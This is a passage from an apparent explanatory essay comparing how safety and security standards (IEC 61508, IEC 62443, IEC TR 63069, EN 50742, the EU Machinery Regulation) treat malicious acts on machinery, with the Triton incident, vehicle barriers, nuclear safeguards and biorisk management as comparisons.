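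This fits IEC 61508, which requires the hazard analysis to include malevolent action but leaves the protective measures to other sources. A safety analyst at the reactor still has to ask what would happen if somebody blocked the temperature signal, and a security engineer then has to prevent the blocking.

The word "unauthorized" leaves some overlap between safety and security. Suppose a technician borrows a colleague's password to clear a jam before the end of a shift. Anyone who has worked in a factory could predict this, so it is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is a safety matter. It is also an unauthorized action, which makes it a security matter. If the safety and security teams each leave it to the other, nobody deals with it.

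The last part of clause 7.4 of IEC TR 63069 covers combining password protection measures, apparently because passwords serve both safety and security. A password on a safety setting stops a tired operator from changing it by mistake and an intruder from changing it on purpose. Safety engineers might accept a simple code that everyone on the shift knows, but security engineers would want a separate one for each person.

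IEC TR 63069 also adopts the IEC 62443 definition of an "inside attack", which comes from somebody who has permission to use a system but uses it in a way that those who gave the permission have not approved. The worker who stamps out gun parts on the factory press still falls outside the general definition of an attack, despite seeming to fit this one. An attack must be a deliberate attempt to evade security services and violate the system's security policy, and a worker who runs an approved program does not evade any security services.

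### Machinery: safety first, then weaknesses

Machine makers have their own guidance, which nearly reverses this order. In its 2018 report on cyber security, ISO puts the safety assessment before the search for weaknesses in the resulting safeguards. If the press does need a network connection, ISO suggests asking whether the connection must be continuous, whether anyone monitors it, whether only authorised people can use it, and whether it could be restricted to reading data.

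This order has an advantage over the security environment because engineers can design the guards without assuming that security works. The security engineers also know what is worth protecting. But a single pass could miss hazards that the security measures introduce, such as a login that slows down a rescue. Whichever team starts, the safety engineers need to check for new hazards once the countermeasures are known.

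IEC TS 63074:2023, IEC's specification on security for machine safety controls, gives more detail on the measures themselves. It replaced a 2019 technical report with the same number, which IEC 62061 cites for security measures. The specification identifies the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to machine safety controls and relates each group of security requirements to its possible influence on those controls. The 2023 edition adds a clause on protecting the controls against corruption, which covers remote access, portable devices, wireless links and attacks through a direct physical connection. Annexes cover events that should trigger a new security assessment and the information that suppliers, machine makers, integrators and users should give one another.

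It focuses on "intentional malicious actions", but IEC exclude intentional manipulation of hardware, such as changing the wiring or exchanging components, and foreseeable misuse by physical bypass. For physical bypass, IEC refer to standards such as ISO 14119 on interlocks. The specification therefore covers an intruder who plugs a laptop into a controller, but not a saboteur who rewires that controller's gate switch to injure the next shift. ISO's report five years earlier also excluded physical sabotage.

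The specification corrects one weakness of IEC 62443, which tends to use the organisation's losses as a proxy for harm to people. It defines cybersecurity as protecting the machine's network and information systems, their users "and other persons" from cyber threats, so a visitor standing next to the press is covered in their own right.

### A password in an emergency

Suppose a worker's arm is trapped under the ram of the press. The gate is open, so the safety controller will not let the ram move in either direction. A technician has to change a safety setting to raise it, but the technician's password expired overnight. An emergency stop would not help because it would leave the ram where it is.

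The security engineers had good reasons for the password. Without it, an operator in a hurry could run the press with the gate open every day, and an intruder could do the same from outside. Engineers would settle the conflict differently depending on which document they followed.

| Document | Where it starts | What it suggests for the trapped worker |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Hazards, including malevolent action | Analyse both the delayed rescue and the misused setting; no rule on passwords |
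| IEC 62443 | Threats to the control system | Keep the password, but do not let it block a function needed for safety |
| IEC TR 63069 | Compatibility of safety and security measures | Carry out a trade-off analysis, with both teams taking part |
| IEC TS 63074 | Effects of threats on the machine's safety controls | Keep strong authentication, above all for remote access, and check its influence on the safety function |
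| ISO/TR 22100-4 | The finished safety design | Design the means of rescue first, then look for ways to attack it |

The answer under IEC 62443 is based on essential functions, which include the operator's ability to see what the equipment is doing and to control it. Part 3-3 does not allow access controls to prevent these functions, or to lock the accounts they depend on, even temporarily. The technician's password should therefore never have been able to expire in this way.

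IEC TR 63069 has principles that support both sides of the dispute. Under its third principle, the expired password is a fault because a security measure has interfered with safety. But under its second principle, taping a permanent emergency password to the side of the press, where anyone could read it, would also be a fault.

A trade-off analysis might begin by estimating how often the password would delay a rescue. If a factory needs to free somebody once every ten years and the password fails on 1 attempt in 50, that would happen once every 500 years on average. The safety engineers could also use how often operators defeat other guards to estimate how often they would abuse an unprotected setting. Nobody has a comparable figure for intruders, so the two sides of the trade-off are not based on the same kind of evidence.

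ISO's order works best here because it can remove the conflict. A designer who thinks about rescue from the start can fit a hand-operated valve that lets the ram move only upwards. The valve needs no password, and an intruder on the network cannot reach it. The setting that allows production with the gate open keeps its password. ISO similarly recommends that machines under remote maintenance have local controls that override remote commands and do not depend on software, so that nobody can bypass them from a distance.

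The same idea works for many machines. Anyone may make the machine safer, but only authorised people may weaken its protection. This works less well where stopping is dangerous, as in some chemical processes, or where halting production would be enough for an attacker.

### SAHARA, FMVEA and STPA-Sec

Engineers who want more than an exchange between safety and security teams can use a joint method, which analyses accidents and attacks together. Three well-known joint methods each extend a safety method.

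SAHARA, a method for cars that Georg Macher and colleagues published in 2015, adds security threats to the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires. The analyst looks for six kinds of threat, including false identities, tampering and blocked services. Each is rated by the resources and knowledge an attacker needs and by how bad the result would be. Threats that could endanger people go to the safety engineers, who treat them like other hazards.

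FMVEA, by Christoph Schmittner and colleagues (2014), extends a table that reliability engineers have used for decades. Each row describes how one component can fail and what happens next. For the gate switch on the press, one row might describe a worn contact that always signals that the gate is closed. FMVEA adds a row for an intruder who forges the same signal. The ram can fall on a hand in either case, but the likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's motives and abilities and on how easily they can reach the switch.

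William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in 2013. The analyst first lists the losses that the people responsible for the system want to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls it. The next step is to identify when a command would be dangerous, such as enabling the ram while the gate is open. The analyst looks for causes only after that, and these may include a broken sensor, a confused operator or an intruder. The method does not require an estimate of how likely an intrusion is.

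| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| SAHARA | Vehicle functions, kinds of threat, ratings for resources, knowledge and severity | A security level for each threat, and a list of threats for the safety analysis |
| FMVEA | Components, ways they can fail, ways somebody can attack them | One table of failures and attacks with causes, effects, severity and likelihood |
| STPA-Sec | Unacceptable losses, a diagram of the control structure | Dangerous commands, scenarios that lead to them, and rules the design must enforce |

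FMVEA has trouble with attacks that combine several small weaknesses, because each row deals with a single cause. STPA-Sec handles combinations better but depends heavily on the analysts, who have to draw the diagram and imagine the scenarios. Of the three methods, only STPA-Sec fits the gun-maker case at all easily. It doesn't require analysts to list "people outside the factory are shot with parts made here" as a loss, but if they do, they can treat an order to stamp such parts as a dangerous command even though nobody has attacked the press.

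The evidence that these methods improve safety is thin. Macher and colleagues tried SAHARA on the control system of a car battery, and Schmittner and colleagues tried FMVEA on an industrial measuring system. *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (2020), a mapping study, cites joint analyses for railways, ships, cars and a pipeline. These examples show that engineers can carry out a joint analysis. To show that it works better than two good separate analyses, researchers would have to give both approaches to comparable teams and count what each team missed, preferably without the method's inventor taking part. Researchers can't settle the question with accident figures, because known attacks on safety systems are very rare.

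A less ambitious approach keeps the safety and security teams separate but makes the links between their work explicit. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) applies this to the software architecture requirements in IEC 61508 and the functional requirements in Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It connects them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which evidence about one item changes the probability of others. If a security requirement is not met, the safety engineers can see which of their claims this weakens. The study is meant to produce a pattern that other projects could reuse, which would help with the problem Bishop describes. But it links two documents, and a plant would still have to check whether the links hold for its own equipment.

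### Triton

In August 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down the process for no apparent reason. That December, the security company FireEye reported that intruders had reached the workstation that engineers use to program the controllers, which were Schneider Electric Triconex models. From there, the intruders had tried to reprogram the controllers with malicious software now known as Triton. The controllers' redundant processors compared their programs, found a mismatch and put the process into a safe state. FireEye thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

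Each controller had a key switch, and Triton could change the program only while the key was in the "program" position, where somebody had left it.

The key and the intruders fall under different halves of clause 7.4. Safety engineers routinely predict shortcuts such as leaving a key in the convenient position, while reprogramming a controller over a network is a matter for security. Neither would have been enough alone. Neither a safety team that assumed the countermeasures were effective nor a security team that assumed staff followed the manual would have had much reason to worry about the key. An analyst considering both might have asked for an alarm whenever the key was out of its normal position.

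IEC TR 63069 came out almost two years later, so following it did not cause the plant's failure. Its second principle, that safety arrangements should not undermine security, covers the key well. But the case is evidence against the strong reading of the first principle, which allows safety evaluations to leave out attacks altogether. Hunter, discussing what appears to be the same attack, similarly concludes that exploiting a vulnerability does not always lead to a dangerous failure, but that engineers must assume it can.

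The shutdown also shows that ordinary safety engineering can stop an attack it was not designed to stop. The comparison between processors is mainly meant to detect hardware faults. It caught the intruders because they made a mistake, and more careful attackers might have loaded the same altered program into every processor.

### From guidance to requirements

No plant has to follow IEC TR 63069, because a technical report contains information and advice. It relies on IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 for requirements. The coming third edition of IEC 61508-1 in turn refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety and security, according to its scope as published by IEC (2026). An engineer looking for a binding rule on coordination may therefore find none in either document.

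Others have still built on the idea. The OPC Foundation leaves security out of its safety specification and expects the final application to have an "appropriate security environment". It also leaves security out of its compliance tests, on the assumption that the underlying communication mechanisms are already secure enough. A plant operator who assumes that a tested product is secure would then be relying on security that nobody has checked.

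In the car industry, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires organisations to maintain communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. The requirement is easy to satisfy, but an auditor can ask for evidence that it has been met.

IEC published firmer joint rules in 2020. *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* set out requirements for the whole life of an industrial control system, including how to resolve conflicts. IEC withdrew it in January 2025, but that does not show that the idea failed, because it was a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document with a limited life.

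Opinions of IEC TR 63069 are divided. *A Comment on IEC TR 63069* (Thomas, 2020) calls it a misleading guide to what safety-critical digital systems need. *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) calls its security environment "overly-strong" and its risk analysis incomplete. Hunter regards the technical report as a good starting point. CENELEC decided in February 2026 to confirm the European edition.

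DIN's *Framework for safety and security*, a project page of the German standards body, lists a successor to IEC TR 63069, the technical specification IEC TS 63069, on which work began in April 2025. It is to contain requirements as well as recommendations for applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 to an industrial control system. Requirements would answer the complaint that the guidance has no force, but they make the wording of the first principle more important. Requiring teams to write down the assumption that countermeasures are effective, name the person who checks it and repeat the safety analysis when it fails would encourage safety and security teams to talk, whereas simply requiring them to make the assumption would give them a formal reason to keep working separately.

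## Is machinery safety taking malice back in?

In 2018 ISO's machinery committee left sabotage out of ISO 12100, saying that safety legislation did not cover it. That will no longer be true in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, begins to apply. It replaces the 2006 directive that the committee relied on, and requires manufacturers to protect people from certain deliberate attacks on machines.

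The recitals, which explain a law's purpose, attribute the change to digital technology. A February 2020 European Commission report found gaps in product safety law concerning artificial intelligence, connected devices and robots. According to Recital 25, "malicious third parties" who affect a machine's safety pose another risk, which should be met with proportionate measures.

### Corruption and malicious attempts

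The detailed duties are in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. Under section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", a device connected to the machine, on the spot or remotely, must not cause a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which the machine's safety compliance depends, and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The same protection extends to hardware that gives access to that software. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, authorised or not.

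Section 1.2.1(a) requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The requirement extends only to what is appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a manufacturer of industrial presses does not have to protect against every possible attacker.

The networked press's remote maintenance connection falls under both sections. If an intruder could use it to raise the ram's force while an operator is reaching in, the maker has failed to meet a safety requirement. Until now, the maker could have said that hackers were a matter for security specialists.

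The duty on misuse is in a separate provision, section 1.1.2(c), which requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, much as the old directive did. Like IEC in IEC 61508, the European Union therefore treated malice as separate from misuse. Nobody can now argue that malicious acts are by nature unforeseeable, because the law describes some of them as reasonably foreseeable. But a manufacturer can argue that "misuse" excludes malice, since otherwise the separate duty would have been unnecessary. The Regulation may thus slightly strengthen the narrow reading of misuse for malicious acts that the new duties do not cover.

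### EN 50742 and its threat assessment

CENELEC started work in summer 2024 on EN 50742, a harmonised standard to support these two sections. IBF Solutions, which sells software to machine makers, reports in *Planned standard for protection against corruption* that the final draft was in its final vote on 5 October 2026. Under CENELEC's *Finalization and implementation of European Standards*, a text counts as ratified five weeks after CENELEC circulates a positive result. The standard does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. It must also be cited in the Official Journal before it gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity, and that may not happen by the time the Regulation begins to apply.

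CENELEC sent a draft of the standard to its national members in December 2025, and the final text may differ in detail. Under the draft, the designer starts with an ordinary ISO 12100 risk assessment, which identifies the hazards. The designer then carries out a threat assessment, looking for vulnerabilities that could defeat the protection against those hazards. The designer must eliminate these vulnerabilities where possible, for instance by disabling a port that only the developers needed, and otherwise mitigate them, perhaps with a login. Finally, the designer explains in the instructions how the user should deal with the rest, such as by never connecting the machine to an untrusted network. ISO recommended much the same order in 2018, but CENELEC makes it a requirement.

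CENELEC defines a connection broadly. It includes a card reader, and even a single wire or the power supply if it can carry information. A simple drilling machine that cannot connect to anything does not need a threat assessment.

The countermeasures must not make the machine less safe. CENELEC's example is encryption that slows down a safety function. If the encryption delayed the press's stop signal by 50 milliseconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 10 centimetres towards the ram.

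CENELEC takes a position close to Ladkin's on probability. It states that nobody can predict whether someone will try to exploit a particular vulnerability, so the assessment must exclude the likelihood of becoming a target. The designer instead considers how easily an attempt could succeed. In an informative annex, CENELEC suggests combining the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure into an "attack potential".

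This goes further than section 1.2.1(a) of the Regulation, which covers only reasonably foreseeable attempts. Under that section, a maker of bakery machines might respectably argue that nobody has ever attacked one and nobody is likely to. But section 1.1.9 does not limit intentional corruption to what is foreseeable, and the draft does not accept the argument as an excuse. CENELEC's approach is easier to apply, since a designer can inspect a login more easily than assess a stranger's motives. However, the draft is not quite consistent, because its descriptions of the protection levels refer to how likely an attack is.

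### Levels 0 to 3

The designer assigns each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL), based on the attack potential and how serious the harm could be. The table lists the conditions for each level and some of the measures.

| Level | When it applies | Access | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety function is completely isolated | No added requirement | No added requirement |
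| SRSL1 | Attack potential is low, or moderate if the harm is reversible | Users and devices prove who they are; changes need authorisation | Integrity check at start-up |
| SRSL2 | Attack potential is moderate, or significant if the harm is reversible | As for SRSL1 | Integrity checks at start-up and periodically; proof of origin at installation |
| SRSL3 | Attack potential is significant or critical, as with an internet connection | Each user or device has a unique identity and specific privileges | Cryptographic checks at start-up and periodically; secure start-up process |

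If the function that stops the ram when the gate opens fails, the ram could crush a hand. That injury is not reversible, so the maker cannot use the concession for milder harm. If technicians can reach the safety controller over the internet, the function probably needs SRSL3. If the maker removes that connection and leaves only a service port in a locked cabinet, the attack potential might fall to low and SRSL1 would be enough. With no outside interface, the level would be 0. The scheme therefore gives makers a financial reason to leave out connections they do not need, which is also the most reliable protection.

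All three upper levels require some way to detect physical tampering, such as a seal that breaks. This requirement is modest, because a seal shows afterwards that somebody opened the controller but does not stop them. It still goes further than ISO's 2018 report and IEC TS 63074, which both left out physical bypassing.

The draft also requires the machine to record changes to safety software and safety settings, as well as any deletion of the log itself. The machine or an external store must keep these records for at least five years. An investigator could learn from them that somebody raised a force limit on a certain night, but not whether that person meant to hurt anyone.

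### Two routes to the same standard

The levels apply only to approach A, the draft's own route, which CENELEC wrote for makers who do not work with IEC 62443. Under approach B, makers who work with that standard follow its part 4-1 for secure development and must meet selected requirements from part 3-3 for the whole machine and part 4-2 for its components.

Approach B does not adjust its requirements to each safety function in the same way. CENELEC asks for security level 2 on the IEC 62443 scale for most groups of requirements, but only level 1 for restricting the flow of data and responding to events. It sets no requirement for confidentiality, which shows how closely the draft keeps to safety. A competitor who copies the press's settings does real damage to the maker but does not put the operator's hands at greater risk.

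The draft accepts both routes equally, and a maker may choose between them according to effort, knowledge and field of application. A small firm with one type of press will probably prefer approach A, while a supplier that already has IEC 62443 processes can reuse them. It is harder to tell whether the two routes would protect the same press equally well, because one set of measures increases with the attack potential and the other is largely fixed. According to IBF Solutions, the standard includes worked examples of the kind of analysis used in approach A, including a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and more are in preparation.

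### The third draft of ISO 12100

EN 50742 depends on ISO 12100 for its list of hazards, and ISO 12100 is under revision. The first draft of the new edition failed in the European vote. The second draft, which ISO put to a ballot on 28 October 2025, failed in both the European and the international vote. The third went to a twelve-week ballot on 20 July 2026, the same date as the British version, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026). That ballot was due to end in mid-October, but no result appears to have become public by early December.

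The third draft of ISO 12100, previewed in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), adds a sentence to the scope that is not in the 2010 edition. The standard would cover the main implications for machinery safety of artificial intelligence and of "vulnerability to cyber threats and data corruption". If members approve this addition, the committee can no longer describe cyberattacks as outside ISO 12100, at least when they affect safety.

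The draft also defines cybersecurity as measures that protect a machine's control system against unauthorised access or attack "that can result in a hazardous situation". This is much narrower than the usual meaning because it leaves out the theft of information. The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is unchanged and still does not mention motive. Like the EU's legislators, the committee has added attacks as a new subject without changing the existing concept of misuse.

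The protective measures are in a new subclause, 6.3.5.17, on cybersecurity and protection against corruption. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* describes them as rough. They include controlling remote access, isolating the machine from networks, locking access to ports, requiring more than one proof of identity, and recording events. For more detail, the draft refers designers to EN 50742 and other security standards.

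Some of the changes fit this less well. According to IBF Solutions, the draft deletes the passage in clause 5.5.3.6 about access to safety functions that are not separate from other functions, which was close to a security requirement. The committee may think the new subclause makes the passage unnecessary, but a list of possible measures doesn't replace an instruction to look for weak points. The list of hazardous events in Annex B also has no entry for events caused by cyberattacks.

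The new edition of ISO 12100 would replace two of the committee's technical reports but not the 2018 report on cyber security, to which it refers readers for details. A designer who followed that reference would read that intentional abuse falls outside ISO 12100. The committee would need to revise or withdraw the report to avoid this.

### Does an attack create a new hazard?

According to a note in clause 5.4.1 of the draft, a cybersecurity breach does not add new hazards, but designers should treat it in a safety assessment as a possible trigger for a hazardous event. CENELEC's draft of EN 50742 likewise states, "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards".

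This is right about the press in the obvious case. An intruder would use the ram, which the safety engineer has already listed, so the security engineer does not have to imagine every disaster from scratch.

The principle is less reliable as a rule for compiling the list of hazards. Suppose the press's software limits the ram's force to half of what the frame can bear. The designer may never have listed a bursting frame, because no ordinary fault could produce enough force. An intruder who removes the limit can break the frame and send pieces of steel across the workshop. By definition the hazard was already there, as a potential source of harm in the machine, but nobody had listed it, so a threat assessment that starts from the list would miss it.

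CENELEC recognises that an attacker could make a machine operate "outside safe parameters", which is what happens here. A simple remedy is for the designer to return to the list of hazards after the threat assessment and ask what the machine could do if each software limit were removed. Neither draft rules this out, but the sentence about new hazards, read on its own, could lead a designer to think it unnecessary.

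### Guards and tolerable risk

The committees' reported disputes over the second draft concerned guards and the idea of tolerable risk, not the new material on cyberattacks. In slides from April 2026, available as IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 REVISION* (2026), France objected that the draft allowed other protective devices around moving transmission parts, such as belts and gears, where guards were impractical. For these parts, the Machinery Regulation permits only fixed guards or interlocked movable guards.

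France also objected that a diagram in the draft seemed to let a manufacturer stop reducing a risk once it was "tolerable". Europe's trade unions had a similar complaint. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, they pointed out that the Regulation refers to residual risk, meaning what is left after the manufacturer has taken protective measures, and does not recognise tolerable risk.

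ISO changed the text on guards in the third draft but kept the diagram. France had said it would vote no again unless both points improved, so another rejection is possible.

The dispute could still affect how designers treat attacks. A maker who may stop at a tolerable risk could decide that attacks on presses are rare and that society accepts the danger, and so leave out the login, while one who must reduce every risk as far as the Regulation requires would have to fit it.

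The Commission had set 20 January 2026 as the deadline for adopting the standards that support the Regulation. IBF Solutions concludes that the European bodies can offer at most the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 for now. In the near term, the delay means that makers will probably begin working under a law that covers malicious attempts while using a general standard whose examples include no malicious person.

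### Consumer products and digital products

Two other EU laws also treat malice as a safety concern. The General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024, and its Article 6 lists aspects to consider when judging whether a product is safe. One is the cybersecurity features needed to protect the product against outside influences, "including malicious third parties", that might affect its safety.

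The Cyber Resilience Act starts from security and covers products with digital elements, such as routers, operating systems and phone-controlled door locks, whether or not they endanger life. The first standard to support it came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The published standard sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support and beyond.

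The long period matters for machines because threats can change after the sale. The Machinery Regulation requires a press to meet the safety requirements when the maker places it on the market or somebody puts it into service. Rules on support and updates are better suited to later threats, and the regulation's recital 25 allows other cybersecurity laws to apply to the same machine.

### Which malicious acts does the Regulation cover?

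The new duties do not cover everything that a malicious person might do with a press.

| Act | Position under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| An intruder raises the ram's force through the network to injure an operator | Covered by 1.1.9 and, if reasonably foreseeable, by 1.2.1(a) |
| An employee with a valid account changes a safety setting to injure a colleague | Covered by 1.1.9 as intentional corruption; doubtful under 1.2.1(a) |
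| A worker tapes down the gate switch to injure the next shift | Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, whatever the motive; no clear duty aimed at the malice |
| An intruder copies the factory's designs | Outside, because nobody is in danger |
| A worker stamps out parts for illegal guns | Outside, on the natural reading |

It is unclear whether section 1.2.1(a) covers employees, because it refers to "third parties", and someone who works at the machine every day may not be one. Section 1.1.9 has no such limit and requires critical software and data to be protected against intentional corruption by anyone. However, a login will not stop an employee who is entitled to log in. The record of changes may be the most useful protection, because an employee who knows about it may fear discovery.

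Two passages seem to cover the gun-maker better than they do, and a shooting victim's lawyer could quote both. Section 1.1.2(c) requires the manufacturer to design a machine to prevent abnormal use if that use would create a risk. Section 1.1.3 requires that products "created during its use" not endanger people's health and safety. Gun parts are products of the press, and they endanger people.

The context makes this reading hard to defend. Section 1.1.3 is about materials and elaborates only on filling, using and draining fluids, so its drafters were probably thinking of toxic coolant, not weapons. Recital 2 describes the Regulation's concern as accidents "caused directly by the use of machinery". Recital 25 limits the manufacturer's measures against malicious third parties to protecting the safety of the product, and a press that makes gun parts is safe for its operator.

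The Regulation mentions weapons only to exclude firearms and other weapons that already come under a separate directive, so that the EU does not legislate twice on the same product. A press used in an arms factory is not a weapon, so the exclusion does not apply to it. Its maker must protect the worker's hands and, from January 2027, must also protect them from an intruder on the network. The maker has no corresponding duty under the Regulation to people who are later shot with the weapons the press helps produce.

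## Who deals with a working product used to do harm?

Harm from a working product is more familiar in road traffic, nuclear energy and biology than in machinery, because a lorry, a store of plutonium or a laboratory freezer full of viruses can kill many people without anyone tampering with it. In these three fields, most of the protection comes from people other than the product's designer.

### Vehicles driven into crowds

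The carmakers' security standard doesn't cover a driver who steers an intact car into a crowd, and the ISO standards that do cover such attacks are about barriers. ISO's *Security and resilience — Vehicle security barriers* (2023), the first part of the ISO 22343 series, describes a test in which a vehicle without a human driver hits a barrier once and the laboratory rates the barrier's performance. The method applies if the vehicle gets no more than 25 metres past the barrier. The standard is for companies that make barriers and organisations that buy them, so it requires nothing of lorry makers.

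The second part is about the site. Its British edition, BSI's *Security and resilience* (2023), covers identifying the threat and the assets at risk, assessing the site, and choosing, installing and operating the barriers. It also covers access points for vehicles. A shopping street still needs deliveries and ambulances, so its owner can't close it to all vehicles.

The series replaced ISO's *Vehicle security barriers* (2013), a workshop agreement known as IWA 14, which had the same split between testing and use. In Britain it also replaced PAS 68, on impact tests, and PAS 69, BSI's *Guidance for the selection, installation and use of vehicle security barrier systems* (2013). ISO is already amending the first part, and the draft is in its *Security and resilience — Vehicle security barriers* (2026).

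At a given speed, a lorry hits a bollard just as hard whether its driver has fainted or wants to kill. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², so it has sixteen times as much energy at 80 km/h as at 20 km/h. Forcing it to slow down therefore protects people even where nothing stops it.

Stockholm applied this idea after April 2017, when an attacker drove a hijacked lorry through a shopping street and killed five people. The city ordered three-tonne stone lions, three times as heavy as the old ones. Transport commissioner Daniel Halldén told The Local that the city planned to place them so that drivers would have to turn and could not build up speed. He also said that such barriers would not work against an attack like the one in New York the same year, in which a driver sped down a bicycle lane.

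Sweden tried to change the vehicle as well. The government commissioned tests of geofencing, in which a vehicle follows rules tied to areas on a digital map. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Geofencing* lists Volvo Cars, the lorry makers AB Volvo and Scania, and the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg among the partners. Euronews (2018) reported on a demonstration that limited a bus to 20 km/h, and noted that authorities could also use the technology to keep vehicles out of an area. Such a limit applies to any driver, including a hijacker. But there were legal obstacles, according to SBS's *Sweden eyes tech to stop terror attacks*.

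Later trials had other aims. *Implementing geofencing in Swedish cities* (Herslöf, 2023) describes small trials in Stockholm involving six delivery vehicles on a street where the city wanted to protect pedestrians, one concrete lorry with a digital permit, and one test vehicle at the exit of a construction site. Gothenburg tried geofenced buses to improve safety and reduce noise and air pollution, according to Oman Observer's *Can controlling vehicles make streets more climate-friendly?*. A trial in Enköping aimed to keep drivers to the speed limit. In *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* (2024), published by VTI, Sweden's road research institute, Christian Howard remains optimistic but admits that the available technology "has its limitations".

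Success in these trials would not show that geofencing stops attackers. If half of a city's lorries had a speed limiter, perhaps half of the speeding accidents would be less severe, but an attacker could look for a lorry without one.

For now, protection depends mainly on whoever controls the street. ISO 22343 is voluntary, so a city or site owner acts when it judges a place to be at risk or when local law requires action. Legitimate drivers bear part of the burden through detours and waits at access points.

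### Nuclear safety, security and safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2023 it published *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, in which two of its advisory groups explain how safety and security fit together. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting their effects, while security means preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. In the worst security case, somebody steals nuclear material, builds a crude bomb from it and sets it off far from where it was stolen.

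Nuclear safeguards are a separate system aimed at states. *Viewpoint*, an article by the IAEA safeguards evaluator Madden, defines them as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not end up in nuclear weapons.

| | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Accidents | Theft, sabotage and other malicious acts | Diversion to weapons by a state |
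| What the operator prepares for | Design basis accidents, which it works out and the regulator reviews | A design basis threat, which the government defines | Inspection of its material and accounts |
| Who checks | National regulator | National regulator | IAEA inspectors |
| Who else takes part | Emergency services | Police, intelligence services, customs | The government, which declares its material |

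Some countries, such as Canada and Britain, have one national regulator for safety, security and the control of nuclear material. France and Australia have one regulator for safety and another for the other two.

Nuclear safeguards deal with the closest parallel to the gun-maker at the press. Suppose a government secretly takes plutonium from the spent fuel of its own reactor. The reactor works as designed and the staff are following orders, so a safety inspector would find no accident and a security guard would find no intruder. Because both might also work for that government, only someone from outside it can credibly check whether plutonium has been taken.

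Much of the checking is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If it has 515 kg, somebody must find out whether the missing 5 kg is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a diversion. The operator keeps the accounts, and the IAEA verifies that the state's declarations are correct and complete. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

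The IAEA has no formal power to enforce safety or security. Countries choose whether to follow its safety standards and security guidance, and its review teams come only if a state asks for them. Even under safeguards, inspectors can discover a diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

Weapons proliferation by states has a separate regime of treaties and inspectors. Weapons in private hands are mainly a security matter. Operators guard the material, and customs officers look for any that goes missing. Since 2004, United Nations Security Council resolution 1540 has required all states to maintain border controls and law enforcement against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related materials. Two conventions also require their member states to punish nuclear terrorism and related crimes.

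This division of work sometimes left dangers uncovered. Specialists long regarded strong radioactive sources, such as those used in medicine and industry, as "self-protected", presumably because the radiation would injure a thief. They treated a safety hazard as a security measure and thought it was enough to keep people at a safe distance. The rise in terrorism changed their minds, since an attacker who expects to die may not be deterred by radiation.

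The advisory groups call the places where safety and security affect each other "interfaces". Some measures help both. For example, putting two cooling systems in separate buildings makes a fire or a saboteur less likely to disable both systems. Other measures conflict, as openness and secrecy do.

The IAEA's organisation reflects the division between safety and security. Five committees and a commission help to write the safety standards, but only one committee supports the security guidance series, which dates from 2006. In 2009 a joint task force proposed a long-term plan to merge the two series, but this had not happened by 2023. The advisory groups recommend a common drafting process and a single glossary for both fields. The IAEA has planned a guide on managing the interfaces between the fields that would count as both a safety guide and a security guide, and would also cover accounting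 for nuclear material.

### Biosafety and biosecurity in one system

Biologists have gone further in combining safety and security. ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), uses "biorisk" to cover both. It defines biosafety as practices and controls that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure to biological materials or their unintentional release, and biosecurity as those that reduce the risk of their loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional unauthorised release.

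"Misuse" is a security term in ISO 35001 and a safety term in Guide 51. A safety engineer and a biosecurity officer who agree to "assess misuse" may therefore be thinking of quite different people.

The duty falls on any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials. The organisation identifies hazards and threats under the same clause and assesses their risks together. A single management system covers protective clothing and good laboratory technique, which mainly prevent accidents, as well as physical security and checks on staff reliability. An inventory of biological materials helps with both safety and security because it can show that a vial is missing, whether someone mislaid it or stole it.

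The 2019 edition of ISO 35001, amended in 2024, is still in force. ISO marked it for revision in November 2025, and work on a new edition has begun. Meanwhile, laboratories can use the technical specification ISO/TS 7446, *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations*.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory's locks do not stop an attacker who can order the dangerous material from a company. Suppliers of synthetic DNA make it from a sequence, a string of letters that the customer sends them. The DNA may have no defects and still be part of a plan to build a pathogen.

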